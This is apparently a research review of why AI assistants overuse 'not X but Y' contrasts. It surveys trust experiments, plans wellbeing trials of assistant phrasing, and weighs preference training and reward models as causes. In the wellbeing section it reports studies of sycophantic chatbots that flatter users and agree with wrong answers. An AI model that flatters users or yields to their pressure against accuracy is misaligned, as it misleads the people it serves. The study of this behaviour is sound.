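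The penalty can disappear when readers aren't prompted to think about AI. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, had 214 people each rate one human-written post and three that AI had reworked. Trust differed between the two kinds of post by only 0.016 points on a five-point scale (95% interval −0.093 to 0.125). When participants were later asked who had written the posts, 49% of their answers were right, 38% were wrong and the rest were undecided. People who said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI tended to rate the reworked ones lower (r = −0.18), but this is only a correlation.

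AI writing can increase trust when readers aren't thinking about AI. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) collected political paragraphs that people had written themselves and versions that AI had drafted or rewritten for them. On a 100-point scale, readers who didn't know about the AI's role rated the AI-assisted writers 7.8 points more confident and their paragraphs 9.5 points clearer.

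In a follow-up, 802 new readers decided how much of 20p to give a paragraph's author. The author would receive three times that amount and could return some of it, so a larger gift showed more trust. Readers gave AI-assisted writers 1.56p more on average. The difference was 0.58p where AI had slightly changed readers' impression of the writer and 2.49p where it had changed it a lot. The study compared whole paragraphs, so it can't show whether contrasts such as "not X but Y" helped or hurt.

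These results are consistent if the penalty depends on readers thinking of AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated? (2026)* similarly notes that suspicion lowers trust where readers believe human and AI texts are mixed, as on Amazon. Users of assistants face this risk mainly when they share a reply with someone else. Inside a chat, the user already knows that AI wrote the text. A stock phrase could still make the reply seem generic, but none of these experiments tested that.

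### An experiment with chat replies

The annoyance labels come from two experts reading research papers. Zamaraeva and colleagues themselves suggest that a contrast that sounds like salesmanship in a paper might sound considerate in a conversation. The experts also did not say whether they trusted an annoying sentence less, and a reader can dislike a phrase but still believe the claim.

An experiment could address both gaps by having ordinary users read a conversation containing ten replies labelled as an assistant's. Different groups would see zero, one or six corrective negations. In only half of the groups that see any, the user in the conversation would first raise the idea that the assistant denies. Plain sentences of the same length would replace the missing negations in versions with fewer of them.

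Each reply would answer a practical question, and two of the ten answers would be wrong. After each reply, participants would decide whether to act on it. At the end, they would rate the assistant's competence and trustworthiness, and then mark any sentence that had annoyed them. They would mark the sentences last because asking about annoyance earlier could make them look for it.

If 10% of people mark the negation when they see only one, the accumulation formula predicts that about 47% will mark at least one out of six. A higher figure would suggest that repetition itself irritates people, and a lower figure would suggest that they get used to the phrase. Another group could see six contrasts in varied wording, to test whether people are reacting to the repeated "it's not X, it's Y" frame or to the contrasts themselves.

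If people marked more sentences but trusted the assistant as much and made equally good decisions, the problem would mainly be one of style. If they began rejecting right answers, the phrasing would be making the assistant less useful. To test the effect on reputation, researchers could send other participants the same replies as emails from a stranger, with no mention of AI, and ask them to rate the sender.

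## How to measure effects on users' wellbeing

A phrase that annoys or comforts users may have no lasting effect on their wellbeing. Several trials have followed people for weeks and surveyed them about their lives as well as the AI model they talked to. These trials varied the assistant's whole manner or the topics it discussed, and none isolated negation or hedging. They still help researchers plan a trial of phrasing, because they show which measures change and how large an effect to expect.

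### Why ratings can't stand in for wellbeing

A satisfaction rating, which companies can collect after every conversation, records the user's opinion of the assistant rather than the user's wellbeing. That opinion can be high even when the help is poor. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions and tested it with a user who kept arguing for wrong answers. The version told to put accuracy before agreement still had the right answer at the end 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the model with no special instructions and 9% for the most flattering version.

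Two hundred people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions. They rated the accurate version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the model with no special instructions. A developer who relied on these ratings would have rejected the version that best withstood pressure. The accuracy scores came from a different task, so the study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The accurate version's tone may have put them off.

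Users can also rate an assistant differently even though its effect on them hasn't changed. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered one measure of trust by 0.18 standard deviations and people's likelihood of returning to the chatbot by 0.15. But it had no reliable effect on how sure they were that they were in the right (−0.08, 95% interval −0.19 to 0.03) or on their willingness to repair the relationship.

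Neither study measured wellbeing. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from a four-week trial. People found warmer versions of a model more engaging and likeable than colder ones, but their emotional health after a month was the same.

### Questionnaires and the period each one covers

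The World Health Organization's WHO-5 index measures wellbeing over the past two weeks. People rate five statements, such as "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits", from 0 ("at no time") to 5 ("all of the time"). Adding the ratings and multiplying by four gives a score from 0 to 100. A score taken right after a conversation mostly reflects the two weeks before it, so researchers should use the index before the trial starts and again at least two weeks later.

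Other scales cover different aspects of wellbeing and different periods.

| What it measures | Scale | Period | Sample item and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| General wellbeing | WHO-5 | Past two weeks | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" (0–5) |
| Depression and anxiety | PHQ-4 | Past two weeks | Little interest or pleasure in doing things (0–3) |
| Positive and negative affect | PANAS | Chosen by the researcher, from this moment to the past year | "Interested", "upset" (1–5) |
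| Loneliness | ULS-8 | In general | "I lack companionship" (1–4) |
| Attachment to the assistant | Kirk and colleagues' weekly questions | This week | "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" (0–100) |
| Mood | Affect grid | This moment | A mark on a grid from unpleasant to pleasant and from sleepy to alert |

Positive and negative affect need separate scores because one can change without the other. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a wellbeing app in which positive affect improved but negative affect did not. A single mood score would hide that difference. Two of the researchers work for the app's maker, and a third holds shares in it.

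Attachment and dependence scales become informative when used alongside a wellbeing scale, since growing dependence with no improvement in wellbeing is a warning sign. They don't measure wellbeing themselves, as someone could miss an assistant because it was useful. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), from a joint project by OpenAI and MIT, lists separate five-point scales for emotional dependence and problematic use, along with the ULS-8 loneliness scale.

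Long questionnaires rely on memory, so a bad afternoon can distort a person's account of two weeks. Short phone surveys avoid this by asking questions such as "How pleasant do you feel right now, from 0 to 100?" at three random times a day. A week produces 21 answers, whose average is steadier than any single answer. Researchers can then compare the averages for the first and last weeks. The surveys also show how long an improvement in mood lasts after a conversation, which a monthly questionnaire can't.

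Frequent surveys can themselves affect people. In the week-long study *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness fell in the control group too, perhaps because participants found the daily check-ins caring. People also recover from bad periods without help. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot built to ease distress over a breakup and followed people for a month. Distress fell by 9.8 points among those who used the chatbot and by 7.3 points in the control group. Without a control group, the chatbot's effect would have looked about four times as large as it was.

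### What the longest trials found

The two longest randomised trials of general chatbot use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), each lasted four weeks. MIT ran the second with OpenAI (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). At the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested personal advice in a single conversation with a later follow-up (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*).

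| Trial | People | Length | What the researchers varied | Effect on wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Four weeks, daily conversations | Text or voice, and type of topic | No significant effect |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Four weeks, every weekday | Five levels of relationship-seeking style | Emotional health 0.00 SD, social health 0.04 SD |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | One 20-minute conversation, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | Personal advice or a chat about hobbies | −0.09 immediately, −0.02 at follow-up |
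| Ibrahim and colleagues (three-week trial) | 1,364 | Three weeks, 12 conversations | Flattering, neutral or challenging replies, or no AI | No difference in affective wellbeing between reply styles; satisfaction with social life 0.20 SD lower with flattering than neutral replies |

SD stands for standard deviation. Luettgau and colleagues' figures are points on a combined score from ten questionnaires, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

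Fang and colleagues assigned people to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but that doesn't show that the chatbot harmed them, because lonely people may use chatbots more. With about 327 people in each of the three modes, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations in a simple comparison of two modes. A single phrase might have a smaller effect, which the trial could easily have missed.

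A loneliness score can also miss changes in whom people want to talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that daily conversations in the same trial shifted people's preferences away from humans and towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal.

Kirk and colleagues controlled the assistant's style more precisely. They trained a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity as it writes, and applied it to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. By multiplying the vector by different amounts, they made five versions of the assistant, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed experiences of its own and showed an interest in the user.

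In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points. The warmer versions also made people six points sadder when the week's conversations ended. But the 95% interval for the difference in emotional health was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a sizeable average effect over four weeks is unlikely. If the trial had stopped after one session, the ratings would have made the warmer versions look like a clear improvement.

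The topic affected emotional health more than the style did. People who discussed emotional and personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated politics (−0.06 standard deviations). A trial of phrasing therefore has to give every group the same mix of topics.

Luettgau and colleagues compared personal advice from GPT-4o with a chat about hobbies. About 76% of people given personal advice later said they had followed it, compared with 60% of the hobby group. But the advice produced no lasting gain in wellbeing over the hobby chat. An assistant can influence what people do without making them feel better, so a trial should record their actions as well as their mood.

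The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to changing only the phrasing. The researchers produced neutral replies by having GPT-4o write a reply, then using a second request to remove any validating or affirming language. Removing only phrases such as "you're not broken" would be a narrower edit of the same kind. But the flattering version was also instructed to support the user's views, so the two groups received different opinions as well as different wording.

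People who talked to the flattering version felt better after each conversation than those who received neutral replies. But over the three weeks, they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with the neutral group's 5.70. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, so flattery seems to have changed how they felt about that time. The group without AI didn't complete the weekly surveys that measured this satisfaction, so the trial can't show whether flattery lowered it or neutral replies raised it.

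*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing through reduced interaction with other people. People whose wellbeing was already declining may have turned to AI companions more, so the link doesn't establish that companionship lowered wellbeing.

### A trial that changes only the phrasing

The trial should begin with a phrasing that could plausibly affect wellbeing. Reassurance by denial, such as "you're not broken", is a better choice than "The bottleneck is the disk, not the processor", which is unlikely to change anyone's WHO-5 score. Such reassurance concerns how users see themselves and often appears when they are upset. OpenAI's replacement of the model known for "you're not broken" doesn't test the phrase's effect, because the update also changed much else.

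Participants should be people who already discuss personal problems with an assistant. In three experiments with 1,951 people, Shi and colleagues found that only those who had chosen AI rated its support higher than support from a human. Paid volunteers who would rather talk to a friend might therefore respond differently from the users who usually see an assistant's negations and hedges.

An assistant would write each reply as usual, and a second model would edit it before the participant saw it. In one group, the editor would replace denials such as "You're not broken" with plain sentences that offer the same comfort, such as "A lot of people find this hard." In the other group, it would keep the denials and make equally small changes elsewhere. Both groups need edited replies because editing can make a reply clumsier. In the three-week trial, only some versions were edited this way, so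 the side effects of editing could have influenced the comparison.

The control group also has to see the phrase often enough. If one reply in ten contains a denial and people read eight replies a day for 20 days, they will see about 16 denials. A third group could see twice as many. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, engagement and attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth and fell at the highest, so comparing only the two extremes would have missed the peak.

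Before the trial, people who don't know its purpose should compare a few hundred pairs of replies and judge whether both versions give the same advice with the same confidence. Average lengths should differ by no more than a few per cent. The researchers should also test for unintended changes. When Kirk and colleagues steered replies to be warmer or colder, coherence hardly changed, but a measure of sycophancy rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. Those settings covered a wider range than their trial used, but the effects of warmth and agreement are still hard to separate in their results.

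A small pilot can reveal problems that appear only in live conversation. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, ran a two-day pilot with 119 people before a five-day trial of personalised advice. They noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, and they changed its instructions for every group. In a trial of reassurance, escalation in only one group could produce a difference between groups that the denials didn't cause.

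Researchers should randomly assign each user to one version of the phrasing for the whole trial. If they randomised each reply instead, users would see both versions, and their wellbeing after a month couldn't be attributed to either one. The comparison also has to match the question. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly assigned human peer. That result helps someone choosing between a chatbot and human company, but a developer choosing between two phrasings needs both groups to use the same assistant, with only the phrasing changed.

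**Checking that people notice.** Participants would estimate how often the assistant had denied that something was wrong with them. The researchers should ask this question last, because it reveals what the trial is about. If both groups gave the same estimate, the edit might have been too slight to matter. But the denials could still have affected people who didn't notice them, so the researchers should also count how many each person received.

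**Preregistering one main outcome.** Before collecting data, the researchers would publish a plan naming one main outcome, such as the WHO-5 score after four weeks, adjusted for each person's starting score. If the phrasing has no effect, a trial that tests 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% level still has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Affect, loneliness and attachment to the assistant would be secondary outcomes. The plan should also state the smallest difference that would matter. The warning-label study set this at 0.15 standard deviations in advance, which made its results easier to interpret.

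**Protecting vulnerable users.** A phrase can harm a minority of users without lowering average wellbeing. If it lowered wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations in one user in ten and raised it by 0.033 in the rest, the average effect would be about zero. Researchers should therefore use scores from before the trial to identify people with symptoms of depression or anxiety, and analyse their results separately. They need to recruit extra people for this, because detecting a difference between the effects in two equally sized subgroups takes about four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

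These participants also need more protection. Before they consent, researchers should tell them that the assistant's wording will vary and that it isn't a therapist. Kirk and colleagues gave everyone a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers, and sent support resources every week. Luettgau and colleagues used a second model to screen every reply and block harmful advice. A trial could combine these safeguards and have a clinician ready to contact anyone whose depression score rises sharply.

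The rules for stopping the trial should compare the rates at which people get worse in each group, because some people get worse in any month. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, about 6–8% of people in every group, including those who talked about hobbies, developed clinically relevant symptoms or became reliably worse. At that rate, a trial with 1,900 people would have about 114 to 152 cases even if the phrasing were harmless. An independent panel could stop the trial if one group's rate exceeded the other's by a margin set in advance.

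### How many people the trial needs

The number of people per group depends on d, the smallest difference the trial should detect, in standard deviations:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false positive, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many people.

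Measuring wellbeing before the trial reduces the number of participants needed, because much of the variation in wellbeing comes from differences between people that existed before the trial. If scores before and after the trial correlate at r, adjusting for the first score multiplies the required number by 1 − r². With r = 0.7, the trial needs 51% as many participants. The figures in the WHO-5 column are based on an assumed standard deviation of 20 points.

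| Difference (SD) | WHO-5 points | People per group | With a baseline, r = 0.7 | Same, if 15% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 175 | 90 | 105 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 390 | 200 | 235 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1,570 | 800 | 940 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 6,280 | 3,200 | 3,770 |

Earlier trials suggest that expecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations from changing a single phrase is too optimistic. The breakup chatbot was designed to reduce distress, yet its advantage over the control group after a month was only 0.26 standard deviations. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, changing a model's whole manner had no detectable effect on emotional health. A trial of phrasing should therefore aim to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations or less, and so start with at least 940 people per group.

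Testing several outcomes further increases the number of people needed. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations with at least 90% power. The simple formula gives about 235 per group at that power, but they had to allow for testing many outcomes.

If the trial finds no significant difference, the width of the confidence interval determines what a developer can conclude. An interval from −0.3 to 0.3 is consistent with both a worthwhile benefit and real harm. A narrower one, from −0.05 to 0.05, would justify choosing the phrasing on other grounds, such as clarity.

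### Small effects and a billion users

A difference of 0.05 standard deviations is about one point on the WHO-5, too small for any one person to notice, but it could matter across a billion users. Suppose wellbeing follows a bell curve and 10% of users fall below a level that calls for help. If a phrase lowered everyone's score by 0.05 standard deviations, about 10.9% would fall below that level, roughly nine million more people. Ibrahim and colleagues argue similarly that small individual effects of flattery can add up across hundreds of millions of users.

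That calculation assumes that the phrase affects everyone equally and that the effect lasts. Both assumptions are doubtful. Many users never discuss anything personal with an assistant, so they would seldom see the phrase. The effect could fade with repetition, as the appeal of Kirk and colleagues' warmer models did, or grow over a year.

A small measured effect may also be noise. Suppose the true difference is 0.05 and a trial has 390 people per group, with no baseline measure. The measured difference would have to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant, so any significant result would either be at least nearly three times the true effect or have the wrong sign. Publishing only the significant trials would make the phrase's effect look much larger than it is.

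A company could reduce random error by testing the phrasing on a million users per group, which would give an interval of about ±0.003 standard deviations. But a larger sample doesn't remove bias. If the phrase made unhappy users slightly less likely to answer the survey, it would appear to improve wellbeing. The company would need to compare response rates between the groups and follow up a random sample of those who didn't answer. Repeating the trial with a different assistant and another way of rewriting the phrase would help show whether a small effect came from the denial itself or from the editing.

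## Whether preference training produces "not X but Y"

Developers who want an assistant to make fewer unneeded "not X but Y" contrasts need to know which stage of training produces them. Preference training probably contributes, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it is the main cause. Many people suspect it because it rewards whatever raters like. Most of the public evidence comes from model-written replies, although one test used sentences from research papers.

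### Seven possible causes

The causes in this table could act together, but each makes a different prediction.

| Possible cause | How it would work | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Human source text | Models learn the contrast from advertising, speeches and motivational posts. | Base models already use it heavily. |
| Example replies | Developers fine-tune the model on replies that contain it. | Use rises at supervised fine-tuning. |
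| Raters' taste | People like replies that sound confident or insightful. | Replies that people choose contain it more often than those they reject. |
| LLM judges | Models that judge replies like it even more than people do. | The gap between chosen and rejected replies is wider when models judge. |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Solving problems rewards self-correction, which spreads to ordinary prose. | Use rises at that stage. |
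| Other models' output | New models train on text that older ones wrote. | Use grows with each generation and spreads between companies. |
| Word-by-word generation | Denying the obvious word first is easier than finding the right one. | All language models overuse it, and they put the denied idea first. |

The human writing that models are trained on explains part of the pattern. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted emphatic contrasts in short English texts by three Claude models and in human texts of the same genres. The models used 1.4 per 10,000 words in encyclopedic prose and 33.5 in speeches, compared with 1.2 and 14.9 for people. The models had evidently learned which genres use more of these contrasts. They also seemed to exaggerate them in speeches, though that difference wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for the number of genres tested.

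Every language model learns from human text, yet some seldom use these contrasts, so something other than human text must raise the rate in the commercial models. "Rather than" was about as rare in GPT-4o's writing as in research papers from 2019. In Mandarin, ten of the twelve open-weight models that Peng and colleagues tested used "not X but Y" at about half the human rate or less.

The word-by-word theory has a similar problem. Oremus explains that after "This is", the words "not just" are a likely and safe continuation, and that the model can then write the obvious description, which makes a punchier one easier to find. Boggia objects that a well-trained model usually produces the word it needs at the first attempt, and so treats word-by-word generation only as an amplifier of the habit. GPT-4o also writes one token at a time but doesn't have the habit. The forms that GPT-6-sol used most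 in research papers, "rather than" and "X, not Y", also put the preferred idea first. If a model has already written "the disk", adding "not the processor" can't help it find those words. The theory could still explain some uses of "it's not X, it's Y".

Experts often suspect that the pattern comes from raters' preferences. Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, told Oremus that reviewers may have given the contrast high marks because it creates an impression of nuance. Boggia calls preference training "probably the decisive" source, but acknowledges having no comparison of models before and after it. Boggia relies partly on Juzek and Ward's study of ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve", which found no evidence that the model's architecture, its method of picking words or its raw training text was responsible. The results were consistent with preference training as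 the cause but didn't prove it.

Zamaraeva and colleagues credit the theory about checkable tasks to the writer Eryk Salvaggio. That kind of training doesn't score wording, so the effect would have to be indirect. It might come from the reasoning that models write before answering, which contains corrections such as "Wait, that's not right". If those corrections lead to more right answers, training will reinforce them, and the pattern could spread to replies that have nothing to correct.

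### Do raters choose replies that contain the contrast?

Zamaraeva and colleagues searched four public collections of preference data for contrasts. One collection comes from the training of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They estimated how much each pattern changed the odds that raters would choose a reply containing it. They adjusted for length, because raters tend to prefer longer replies, which also have more room for a contrast. In the table, 1 means that the pattern made no difference.

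| Pattern | HelpSteer2 (people judged) | HelpSteer3 (people judged) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4 judged) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o judged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rather than | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| not X but Y | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| X, not Y | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |
| not only X but Y | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| instead of | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

If two replies are equally good and only one contains "rather than", an odds ratio of 1.37 means raters choose that reply about 58% of the time, and an odds ratio of 1.09 means they choose it about 52% of the time.

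Human raters rewarded "rather than" more than the two models did, and both models penalized "not X but Y". This is evidence against LLM judges being the original source of the habit, at least for judges of that generation. It is only weak evidence that the habit came from human raters' taste, because the replies in a pair differ in many ways. A reply that explains why one option is better than another will often contain "rather than", and raters may have been rewarding the explanation.

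A preference this small can still make a model use the phrase much more often. In theory, DPO multiplies the odds that a reply contains a feature by e^(d/β), where d is the extra reward the feature earns and β is a setting that limits how far the model moves from its starting point. An odds ratio of 1.37 corresponds to a d of ln 1.37, or about 0.31. With β at 0.1, a common choice, the odds of using the phrase would rise about 23-fold, while a ratio of 1.09 would raise them only 2.4-fold. Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, so these multiples are only a rough guide to how much a few percentage points in raters' choices could matter.

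Peng and colleagues searched for the Mandarin "not X but Y" in the preference data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. It appeared more often in the chosen replies than in the rejected ones, by 14.7% for Tülu 3 and 26.5% for OLMo 2, though the underlying counts are less impressive.

| Data | Pairs | Chosen replies with the contrast | Rejected replies with it | Odds ratio after adjustment (95% interval) |
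|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 271,958 | 86 | 75 | 0.95 (0.67–1.33) |
| OLMo 2 | 376,910 | 253 | 200 | 1.04 (0.84–1.29) |

A gap of 86 to 75 could easily arise by chance. The gap for OLMo 2 is harder to attribute to chance, but the last column shows that both preferences disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length and the share of Chinese text. The intervals are wide enough to be compatible with a moderate preference in either direction. The collections also share most of their prompts, so one can't independently confirm the other.

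### What reward models and judges prefer

Comparing minimal pairs removes most other differences between replies. Zamaraeva and colleagues had four open reward models score 424 research-paper sentences containing "rather than", each in three versions: as written, without the contrast clause, and with a plain clause of equal length in its place.

All four reward models scored the original sentence higher on average than the shortened one. More than half of that gain came from the extra text, since replacing the contrast with a clause of equal length produced much of it too. The original still outscored the equal-length version in 67% to 71% of sentences, by an average of 0.26 to 1.13 points depending on the reward model. Under the standard formula for reward scores, those leads predict that a rater would choose the original about 56% to 76% of the time.

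The reward models may have preferred the original sentences for their content rather than the contrast, since each sentence had only one replacement clause. All four models come from the same family, Skywork-Reward-V2, and for sentences from 2019 only two showed a clear preference. Three of the four gave higher scores to clauses that had annoyed one of the study's readers, so a reward model can push an assistant towards phrasing that bothers some people.

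Peng and colleagues had reward models compare the Mandarin "not X, but Y" with "Y, not X" and with Y alone. To control for quality, they looked separately at pairs that another model had scored as equally good. The table shows how often each reward model preferred "not X, but Y" in those pairs, excluding ties.

| Reward model | Original preferred to "Y, not X" | Original preferred to Y alone |
|---|---|---|
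| FsfairX | 78% | 68% |
| Skywork | 73% | 69% |
| OffsetBias | 73% | 53% |
| ArmoRM | 55% | 69% |
| InternLM2 | 36% | 54% |

Three of the five clearly preferred the original order, although both versions deny the same thing. Each percentage comes from only 41 to 57 pairs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Editing can make a fluent sentence slightly clumsier in ways that the quality scores don't measure. The study also didn't control for length, and the answers that kept only Y were shorter.

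Reward models learn to favor other surface features in much the same way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and LLM judges preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. The paper linked such biases to imbalances between the chosen and rejected responses in the training data.

Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, also compared the Mandarin versions. Peng and colleagues converted their verdicts to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference and higher scores favour the original over Y alone. Claude favoured the original about equally when nothing in the context had raised X (an average of 0.630) and when the correction was needed (0.632). GPT's preference for the original was much weaker, averaging 0.519 when nothing had raised X, and it also hardly changed when the correction was needed.

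Claude Sonnet 5.5 had earlier sorted the same uses into needed and unneeded ones, and people audited its labels. It can evidently draw the distinction when the instructions spell it out, but it didn't do so when asked only to compare quality. For example, the commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title rejects a view nobody had expressed. Claude called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

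### Does use rise during training?

If preference training produces the habit, a model should use the contrast more after that stage than before it. Peng and colleagues took the prompts they had used to count the contrast in commercial models and gave them to five open-weight model families, using versions saved at different stages of training. In all five, use of "not X but Y" rose from the base model to the fine-tuned one, by 0.02 to 0.17 uses per 10,000 characters. Two families also had a version trained with DPO, a preference-training method, and use rose again, by 0.15 in Tülu 3 and 0.12 in OLMo 2.

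Seven rises out of seven would be unlikely if rises were only as probable as falls, but some of the rises are fragile. Leaving out answers that hit the length limit turns OLMo 2's rise at fine-tuning into a fall. Heavy repetition in some answers contributed much of the density in Xiaomi's MiMo. The increases are also small. The rise at DPO was 0.15 uses per 10,000 characters. By the same measure, the commercial models ranged from 1.1 for GLM to 3.1 for Qwen, so the rise is about a seventh of the lowest rate and a twentieth of the highest.

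Zamaraeva and colleagues found no rise when they had three versions of Tülu 3 write research papers. The 100 first drafts contained 23 uses of "rather than" after supervised fine-tuning, 21 after DPO and 26 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Both studies tested the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 but measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

| | Peng and colleagues | Zamaraeva and colleagues |
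|---|---|---|
| Language | Mandarin | English |
| Construction | "not X, but Y" | "rather than" |
| Task | Answers to general prompts | Research papers written from titles and abstracts |
| Sample | 1,061 prompts | 100 papers |
| Change in Tülu 3 at DPO | Up 0.15 per 10,000 characters | 23 uses before, 21 after |

The English count is too small to rule out a moderate increase. A 50% rise from 23 uses would give about 35, and chance alone could produce a difference that large. The judge in Tülu 3's preference data also favoured "rather than" only slightly, with an odds ratio of 1.09. A model trained on choices like those in HelpSteer2 might have changed much more.

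The rise in Mandarin is harder to trace to raters, because after adjustment the chosen replies in Tülu 3's data did not clearly use the construction more than the rejected ones. DPO could have raised the rate indirectly, for example by making answers more explanatory. The measured rate would also rise if the model answered in Chinese instead of English more often, because the researchers divided the number of Mandarin contrasts by the total number of characters in all languages.

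Tülu 3 also provides the only direct test of the theory about checkable tasks. The increase from 21 uses to 26 doesn't really support the theory, but commercial models may get far more training on such tasks. GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol, which reason before answering, used "rather than" 20 to 25 times as often as GPT-4o in papers based on 2019 originals. That fits the theory, but the newer models probably also differ from GPT-4o in their source text, example replies and preference data.

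Research on other features of style suggests that later training moves models away from human writing, though it doesn't always add a tic. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the model that performed best overall in English was a base version of Llama 3.1. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found that later training removed em dashes from an 8-billion-parameter model's writing. The base version used four in about 8,200 words, and the fine-tuned version used none in about 9,200. Four dashes are very few, but the result fits the view that the effect of later training depends on what it rewards.

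### What a request for honesty does

Developers often ask for honesty, both in instructions to models and in the criteria for judging replies. Zamaraeva and colleagues used the UltraFeedback collection to test how such an instruction affects wording. UltraFeedback's creators generated about 256,000 replies with models from 2023, adding a principle to each prompt. They chose the principle at random, so differences between the groups should reflect the instruction. The table compares three principles with a request to be helpful. A value of 1 again means no difference.

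| Pattern | Honesty | Truthfulness | State your confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| not X but Y | 1.34 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| rather than | 1.15 | 1.08 | 0.85 |
| instead of | 1.13 | 1.07 | 0.79 |
| not only X but Y | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

If 5% of replies contained the corrective "not X but Y" when models were asked to be helpful, about 6.6% would when they were asked to be honest. The amplifying form, "not only X but Y", would fall from 5% to about 3.5%. Asking models to state a confidence level did not make any of these forms more common, perhaps because stating confidence leaves less need to qualify the claim in other ways.

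Nobody checked whether the extra corrections were needed. Part of the increase could be an improvement, since an honest reply to a mistaken user should contain more corrections. The experiment also changed only the instruction, and training on ratings of honesty might have a different effect. In the public data, ratings that take honesty into account don't seem to favor "not X but Y". The GPT-4 and GPT-4o judges both marked down replies that used the phrase, although honesty was among their criteria.

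### Why comparing two replies can miss repetition

Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that preference training produces "not X but Y" because raters judge replies one pair at a time. A single reply can look careful when it names a stronger claim and rejects it. The pattern becomes a problem only after a reader has seen it many times, and a rater who sees two replies cannot record that.

Suppose a "not X but Y" contrast adds two points to a reader's opinion of a reply, minus one point for every contrast that reader has already seen that week. Raters who each see only one contrast would all add two points. For a user who reads ten in a week, the contrasts add 20 points and subtract 45 (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9), for a total of −25. Training on these ratings would teach the assistant a habit that its users dislike, even though every rater judged correctly. More careful raters wouldn't help, because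 they don't see the other replies a user reads. A reward model that scores one reply at a time has the same limitation.

Raters can see repetition within a reply, and one dataset weakly suggests that they dislike it. Among OLMo 2's replies that use the Mandarin contrast, the chosen ones use it 1.21 times on average and the rejected ones 1.36 times. Tülu 3's data show the opposite, with 1.69 uses in the chosen replies and 1.21 in the rejected ones. But one chosen reply contains 41 uses, and without it the averages are almost equal.

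Researchers could easily test this conjecture by showing raters ten replies from each of two models, identical except that one model uses "not X but Y" in most of them. If raters preferred the contrast in single pairs but disliked it in sets of ten, comparing replies in pairs would be part of the reason models overuse it.

### The experiment that would settle it

Peng and colleagues outline a controlled retraining. Every run would start from the same fine-tuned model and use the same prompts, mix of sources and amount of preference training. Only the replies that contain the contrast would change. At least three versions of the data would be useful:

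- the original pairs
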